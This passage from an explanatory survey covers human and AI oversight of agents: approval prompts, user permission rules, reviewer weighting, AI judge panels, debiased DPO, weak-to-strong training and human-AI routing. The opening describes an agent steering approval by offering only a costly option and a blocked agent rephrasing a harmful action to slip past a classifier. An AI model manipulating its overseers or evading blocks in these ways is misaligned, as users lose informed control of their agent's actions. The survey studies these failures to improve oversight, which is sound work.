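The system can also offer a bad set of choices. Suppose an agent could book any of three suitable flights but proposes only the most expensive. If the trip is worth 10 to the user and that flight costs 9, the user gains 1 by approving it and 0 by blocking it, so a rational user approves. The user never learns that another flight costs 4. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. But they were frustrated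 when an agent chose among several valid options without consulting them, even though it asked before placing an order. Eight participants also described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, and often missed actions as they did.

A blocked agent may also try the same action in another form. If each version of a harmful action had an independent 17% chance of getting past a classifier, the chance that at least one of three attempts would get through is 43%. Claude Code tells the agent not to work around a block, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

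### Better requests for approval

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when a prompt shows more of what an agent has done. They divided 80 volunteers among four prompt designs, and each person judged six safe and six harmful proposals. The last two designs contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other connected the relevant steps and stated what the action would do overall.

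| Prompt | Harmful actions approved | Safe actions approved | J | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.37 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.47 | 23 s |
| Details, user's rules and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.55 | 39 s |
| Same facts, with a summary of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.62 | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The summary seemed to help more than the full log, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with either design. Half of all the proposals were harmful, which probably made the volunteers more alert than someone who has just approved 50 routine commands. A prompt that takes twice as long to judge could increase fatigue unless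 the system asks less often.

The summary must come from a source that the agent can't influence. Hossain and colleagues use a separate monitor that records what the agent does and which files it used to make others. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ties each approval to a specific effect and generates the approval prompt from that effect. When language models acted as approvers, an agent's justifications made them more likely to approve actions that broke the rules. This design largely removed the problem, even when the approvers could still see the justifications.

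Approving a whole plan requires fewer decisions than approving each step, and people reject plans far more often than single commands. But they may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than dangerous ones, and an agent can depart from a plan after the user approves it. Permissions with narrow limits also reduce the number of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a specific boundary, not to every use of a tool.

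Asking less often doesn't by itself make people more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs with 113 people without a professional software background. One group had to approve or block each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each simulated day included seven actions that went beyond the user's request. Setting rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that reviewed each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer.

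The rules did little because people rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was ready to act. Users in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

The evidence for automated review is currently strongest for obvious dangers. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. But these were single, clearly dangerous commands, and people may help more when the danger depends on something only they know. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

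## Trusting the overseer on some cases and not on others

Anthropic advises letting a classifier check routine commands and having people review high-stakes changes. A developer who follows this advice relies on human judgment in some cases and not at all in others. Developers can make this kind of selection by giving accurate reviewers more weight, dropping labels that look doubtful, training only on cases that people can judge, or sending each case to whichever judge, human or AI, is more likely to be right. Each method requires estimating where a judge is reliable, usually without knowing the right answers.

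### Weighting reviewers by accuracy

Suppose several reviewers each say whether an answer is good or bad. Good and bad are equally likely beforehand, reviewer i is right with probability pᵢ either way, and the reviewers' errors are independent. Reviewer i is then pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely to vote "good" when the answer is good as when it is bad. Independence lets us multiply these ratios across reviewers, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each reviewer's vote therefore has a weight of

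wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)),

added for a "good" and subtracted for a "bad". If the total is above zero, the answer is more likely to be good. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors.

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the weaker reviewers have a combined weight of 2.03, too little to outvote the stronger one, but six have 2.43, which is enough. A developer with one 90% reviewer and five 60% reviewers could therefore discard the five without changing any decision, but would lose evidence about how certain each decision is. When all five agree with the stronger reviewer, the decision is right 98.6% of the time. When all five disagree, it is right only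 54% of the time, and the developer might want to check it again.

With six weaker reviewers and one stronger one, a majority vote that counts everyone equally is right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the stronger reviewer alone and 90.1% for the weighted vote.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

The weights require each reviewer's accuracy, which a developer can't measure directly if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records. Their method alternates between two estimates, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) explains. In practice, it can run as follows:

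1. Guess the right answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each person's error rates as if the guesses were right.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

It may seem circular, but agreement between people does contain information about their accuracy. Let c₁₂ be twice the rate at which reviewers 1 and 2 agree, minus 1. If their errors are independent, c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). With a third reviewer, we can solve for the first one's accuracy:

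(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose reviewer 1 agrees with each of the other two reviewers 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. The right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so reviewer 1 is right 90% of the time, assuming reviewers do better than chance. This estimate is very sensitive to sampling error. If the 52% were measured as 51%, the formula would give an impossible accuracy of 107%.

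Dawid and Skene's full model gives each person a separate error rate for each true answer, which matters when approvals and rejections differ in value. A reviewer who rejects 30% of bad answers and 1% of good ones has a weight of 3.4 when rejecting but only 0.35 when approving. A developer can therefore trust that person's rejections and largely ignore their approvals. But rates averaged over all subjects still won't reveal any subject on which the reviewer's J is negative.

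Developers can also test reviewers on questions with known answers, but short tests give extreme results. Someone who gets five out of five right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich consider the weight p̂ − ½ for such cases, where p̂ is the share of test questions the reviewer got right. This weight is safer but undervalues an excellent reviewer, since five reviewers with 60% accuracy would now outvote one with 90%. Berend and Kontorovich also give a Bayesian rule, which starts from a prior belief about each reviewer's accuracy. With a flat prior, five out of five gives a weight of 1.8.

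### When reviewers share their errors

Suppose the six 60% reviewers all judge by tone and always give the same answer. Together they provide only as much information as one of them, but the formula still gives them a combined weight of 2.43. They therefore outvote the 90% reviewer in every disagreement, and the accuracy of the weighted vote falls from 90% to 60%. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* uses the same extreme case, voters who all vote alike, to show why a large majority needn't be right when votes aren't independent.

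Shared errors also distort the estimates of accuracy. If reviewers 2 and 3 always agree, c₂₃ is 1, and the formula gives them an accuracy of 100% and the real expert 58%. A pharmacist among reviewers who all reward warmth would look like the unreliable one. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that Dawid and Skene's method is sensitive to a wrong model, whereas majority voting is robust to one, though it keeps any bias that most reviewers share.

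Panels of AI judges have this problem too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten AI judges provided only as much independent evidence as 3.5, even when all ten agreed. A common formula for this effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges are worth 3.5 when ρ is about 0.21, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. If each judge is right 70% of the time, ten independent judges who agree would be right 99.98% of the time, but 3.5 would be right only about 95% of the time. Using different model families or prompts didn't remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the whole panel, because the redundant votes of weaker judges diluted its own.

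### Dropping or discounting doubtful labels

Instead of weighting people, a developer can weight individual labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small language model on 30% of the human comparisons in a dataset, as a reward model. The small model then labelled the other 70%, and a larger model trained on those labels. They tried two ways of using the small model's confidence. One kept only the 30% of pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward, Δ. The other kept every pair but multiplied its DPO loss by

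C = 2σ(Δ) − 1,

where σ is the logistic function. A pair on which the small model gives its choice a 55% chance of being the preferred answer gets a weight of 0.1, and a pair at 95% gets 0.9. This weight has the same form as Berend and Kontorovich's p̂ − ½, doubled.

The table compares both methods with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. Each score is how often a separate reward model rated the trained model's answer above its starting model's answer.

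| Models and data | All human labels | Surest 30% of weak labels | All weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| OPT, helpfulness | 70.2% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| OPT, both | 71.9% | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 65.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 58.5% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen, both | 72.7% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

Weighting did better than the full set of human labels in five of the six settings. Filtering clearly did so only on harmlessness, and its best cut-off varied between datasets. These results are surprising because the small models agreed with the human labels only 63–69% of the time. One explanation is that fitting a model to people's choices removes some of their inconsistency, as in judgmental bootstrapping. Another is that the reward model used for scoring favours the same kinds of responses as the small model. The experiment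 can't distinguish between these explanations because no people judged the results. Each figure comes from a single run, and the starting models had been trained on different labels, so the scores may not be fully comparable.

Confident labels can still be wrong, as can the stable signs in SignCert-PO. If the small model had learned to prefer warmth, filtering or weighting pairs by its confidence would concentrate training on the pairs whose labels most reflect that bias.

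### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

A small sample of trusted human labels can reveal a bias in an AI judge that the judge's confidence can't. Suppose an AI judge approves 70% of 10,000 answers. People also judge 500 similar answers and approve 60% of them, while the AI judge approves 72% of the same 500. The AI is too lenient by 12 percentage points, so the corrected approval rate is 58%. If every disagreement was over an answer that the AI approved and people rejected, this estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 points for the 500 human labels alone. Using the AI labels this way gives about the same precision as 1,000 human labels, without adding the AI's bias.

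Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this correction to DPO. Let ℓ(AI) be the DPO loss on a pair with the AI's label, and ℓ(human) the loss on the same pair with the human's. Their method, Debiased DPO (DDPO), minimizes

average of ℓ(AI) over the AI-labelled pairs − average of w·[ℓ(AI) − ℓ(human)] over the trusted pairs.

The weight w adjusts for differences in how the two sets of answers were generated. If a kind of answer appears twice as often in the AI-labelled set as in the trusted set, each trusted answer of that kind counts double. The weight doesn't adjust for differences in the prompts, so if people label only easy prompts, the correction measures the AI's bias on easy prompts and applies it to hard ones.

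When the human and the AI agree about a trusted pair, the two losses in the bracket cancel. When they disagree, the bracket is proportional to the margin by which the model favours the AI's choice, and training can lower this margin without limit. A flexible model could therefore memorise a few disagreements instead of learning the pattern behind them, as with complementary labels.

The guarantee for DDPO rests on four assumptions:

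- Human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward that the trained model can represent.
- No relevant answer has a vanishing chance of appearing.
- The family of models isn't too flexible.
- AI and human labels disagree on a given pair at a rate of at most about ν.

Under these assumptions, with N AI labels and n trusted labels, the trained model's shortfall in reward is roughly proportional to √(1/N) + √(ν/n), plus a term for errors in estimating w. If ν is 0.1, training needs a tenth as many trusted labels as it otherwise would. A second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but must generate new answers throughout training.

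In most of the DDPO tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In the last row of the table, a small language model supplied the cheap labels and a larger one supplied the trusted labels. The figures show how often a judge preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's output (for film reviews) or to a reference answer (for the other tasks).

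| Task | DPO, all labels treated alike | DDPO | DPO, all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, cheap labels from a small model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The method is meant to handle biased labels, and only the last row of the table tests this, because random flips add noise rather than bias. The "human" labels in that row also came from a language model. Xia and colleagues didn't compare DDPO with ordinary DPO trained on the trusted 20% alone, so the table doesn't show how much the cheap labels contributed.

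### Training on cases that people can judge

People can judge some questions much better than others. Easy-to-hard training uses human labels only for the cases people can judge and relies on the model to generalize to harder ones. A related approach breaks a hard question into parts that people can judge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to 2018 work by Christiano and colleagues, and cites the use of human feedback to summarize whole books in 2021 as an early success.

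Weak-to-strong training uses all of a weaker judge's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 paper, with a weak model in the role of the human and a stronger model as the learner. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct labels, the gap is 20 points. A strong model that scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels has recovered three quarters of it.

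Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, examine what a strong model's disagreement with its weak teacher implies. Let R_w be the weak model's average squared error in predicting the true reward, R_s the strong model's, and M the average squared difference between their predictions. They prove that

R_s ≤ (√R_w + √M)².

Suppose R_w is 0.09 and M is 0.04. The strong model's error could be as high as 0.25. The same argument gives a lower limit of 0.01, reached when every disagreement moves the strong model towards the truth. We therefore can't tell from the amount of disagreement whether the strong model has corrected its teacher or made new mistakes.

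R_w and M each split into a bias, a variance for each of the two quantities compared, and a covariance between them. Osooli and colleagues estimated such terms for four training methods on two datasets, using each model's confidence in the answer people preferred. They compared these terms with the share of the strong model's errors in which it gives the right answer less than a 25% chance while the weak model gives it between 25% and 75%. They call this blind-spot deception, though the name doesn't imply intent. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% and rose with the variance of the strong model's confidence (rank correlation 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme case).

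Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. A model whose confidence always stays near 50% has a low variance and can't be confidently wrong. The correlation is also based on only eight combinations of method and dataset, and variance didn't explain everything. On one dataset, the method with the most blind-spot errors had a lower variance than another method with fewer than half as many. Where the errors fell also depended on how the weak model had been trained, so a strong model's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal them.

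Osooli and colleagues also review work by Yang and colleagues (2025), who found similar blind-spot failures in models trained with DPO and proposed training through models of intermediate strength. Shin and colleagues (2025), also covered in the review, argue that success depends on the data, particularly on how much overlap there is between the patterns the weak model can learn and those the strong model can learn. On this view, an overseer's labels on easy questions would help with hard questions only if the two kinds of question have enough in common.

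### Routing cases between people and AI

An AI judge can also handle some cases while people handle the rest. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes this as one way to combine the different strengths of AI and people.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested using human ratings only where an AI fact-checker was unsure, on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI, which had a search engine, rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched the most common one. If the confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the majority vote of human raters instead. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time and people alone 80.6%, but the combination reached 89.3%. On the 280 sentences that went to human raters, people were right 71.3% of the time and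 the AI 60.5%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain looks slightly larger than it would on new ones, although a range of cut-offs gave an improvement.

Researchers have since found it hard to repeat this success on other tasks. Xu and colleagues tried routing on questions that ranged from science to detecting deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and the combination 69.3%, a difference too small for their study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

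*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 safety-related questions chosen to be hard for both people and AI. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so perfect routing, which sends each question to whichever judge is right, would have reached 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and judges, even the routing rule that did best on the test questions was on average 0.3 points worse than the better judge alone.

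Sonnet was right and people were wrong on 15.5% of questions, and a routing rule has to distinguish these from the questions where people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Accuracy would fall by 1.4 points if the rule sent people half of each kind, but rise by 2.5 points if it sent them half of the questions only they got right and a quarter of those only Sonnet got right.

Giving people AI help can make their judgments less useful for routing. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. They did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison. In Xu and colleagues' study, people shown two candidate answers were 17.4 points more accurate where the AI was right,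 with no clear gain where it was wrong.

Jain and colleagues had more success when they showed raters only search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. This raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Even this stopped helping as the raters gained practice.

Developers could use the same approach to choose which preference comparisons people label. Afzali and colleagues gave little weight to pairs on which their small model was unsure, but developers could send those pairs to people instead. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that this would help only if people are more accurate than the model on those pairs and the model's confidence predicts its errors well.

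### Minority views and hard cases

The main objection to selecting feedback this way is that confidence and agreement are lowest on hard cases and where people hold different values. Filtering by them can therefore remove the judgments that oversight most needs.

Suppose 20% of people object to a certain kind of answer. Five random reviewers judge each example, and the developer keeps only examples on which at least four agree. About 74% of the examples remain, and most reviewers favour the answer in 99.1% of those, so the labels show almost no trace of an objection that a fifth of people hold.

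Weighting by accuracy can be even worse for a minority. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each question has one right answer. If most reviewers like a human-sounding assistant and one consistently doesn't, the method may estimate that this reviewer is right only 20% of the time. The resulting weight is −1.39, so each objection counts as an approval. The same could happen to someone with a conditional preference, such as accepting insults only on request.

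One reply is to weight judgments by accuracy only on questions with a right answer, such as what dose is safe, and to treat questions of taste separately. Recording who gave each judgment also keeps the minority's view visible, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give it.

Dropping hard cases from training is reasonable if nobody can judge them, because labels close to chance add mostly noise. But Jain and colleagues' raters were clearly better than the AI where the AI was unsure, so low confidence is a reason to ask someone else before discarding a case. A developer can also leave a doubtful case out of training and still have a person check it before release.

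Neither reply helps when an AI judge is confident and wrong, because those cases never reach a person. Shi and colleagues recommend testing assistance methods on such cases, and suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. Developers can also send people a random sample regardless of confidence, which would supply the trusted labels that Xia and colleagues' correction requires. Rare failures take many checks to find. If 0.5% of confident approvals are wrong, a developer needs about 600 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Developers can make better use of people's time by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm. If they check 10% of medical answers and 1% of the rest, they can keep the overall error estimate unbiased by counting each medical check as 10 answers and each non-medical check as 100.
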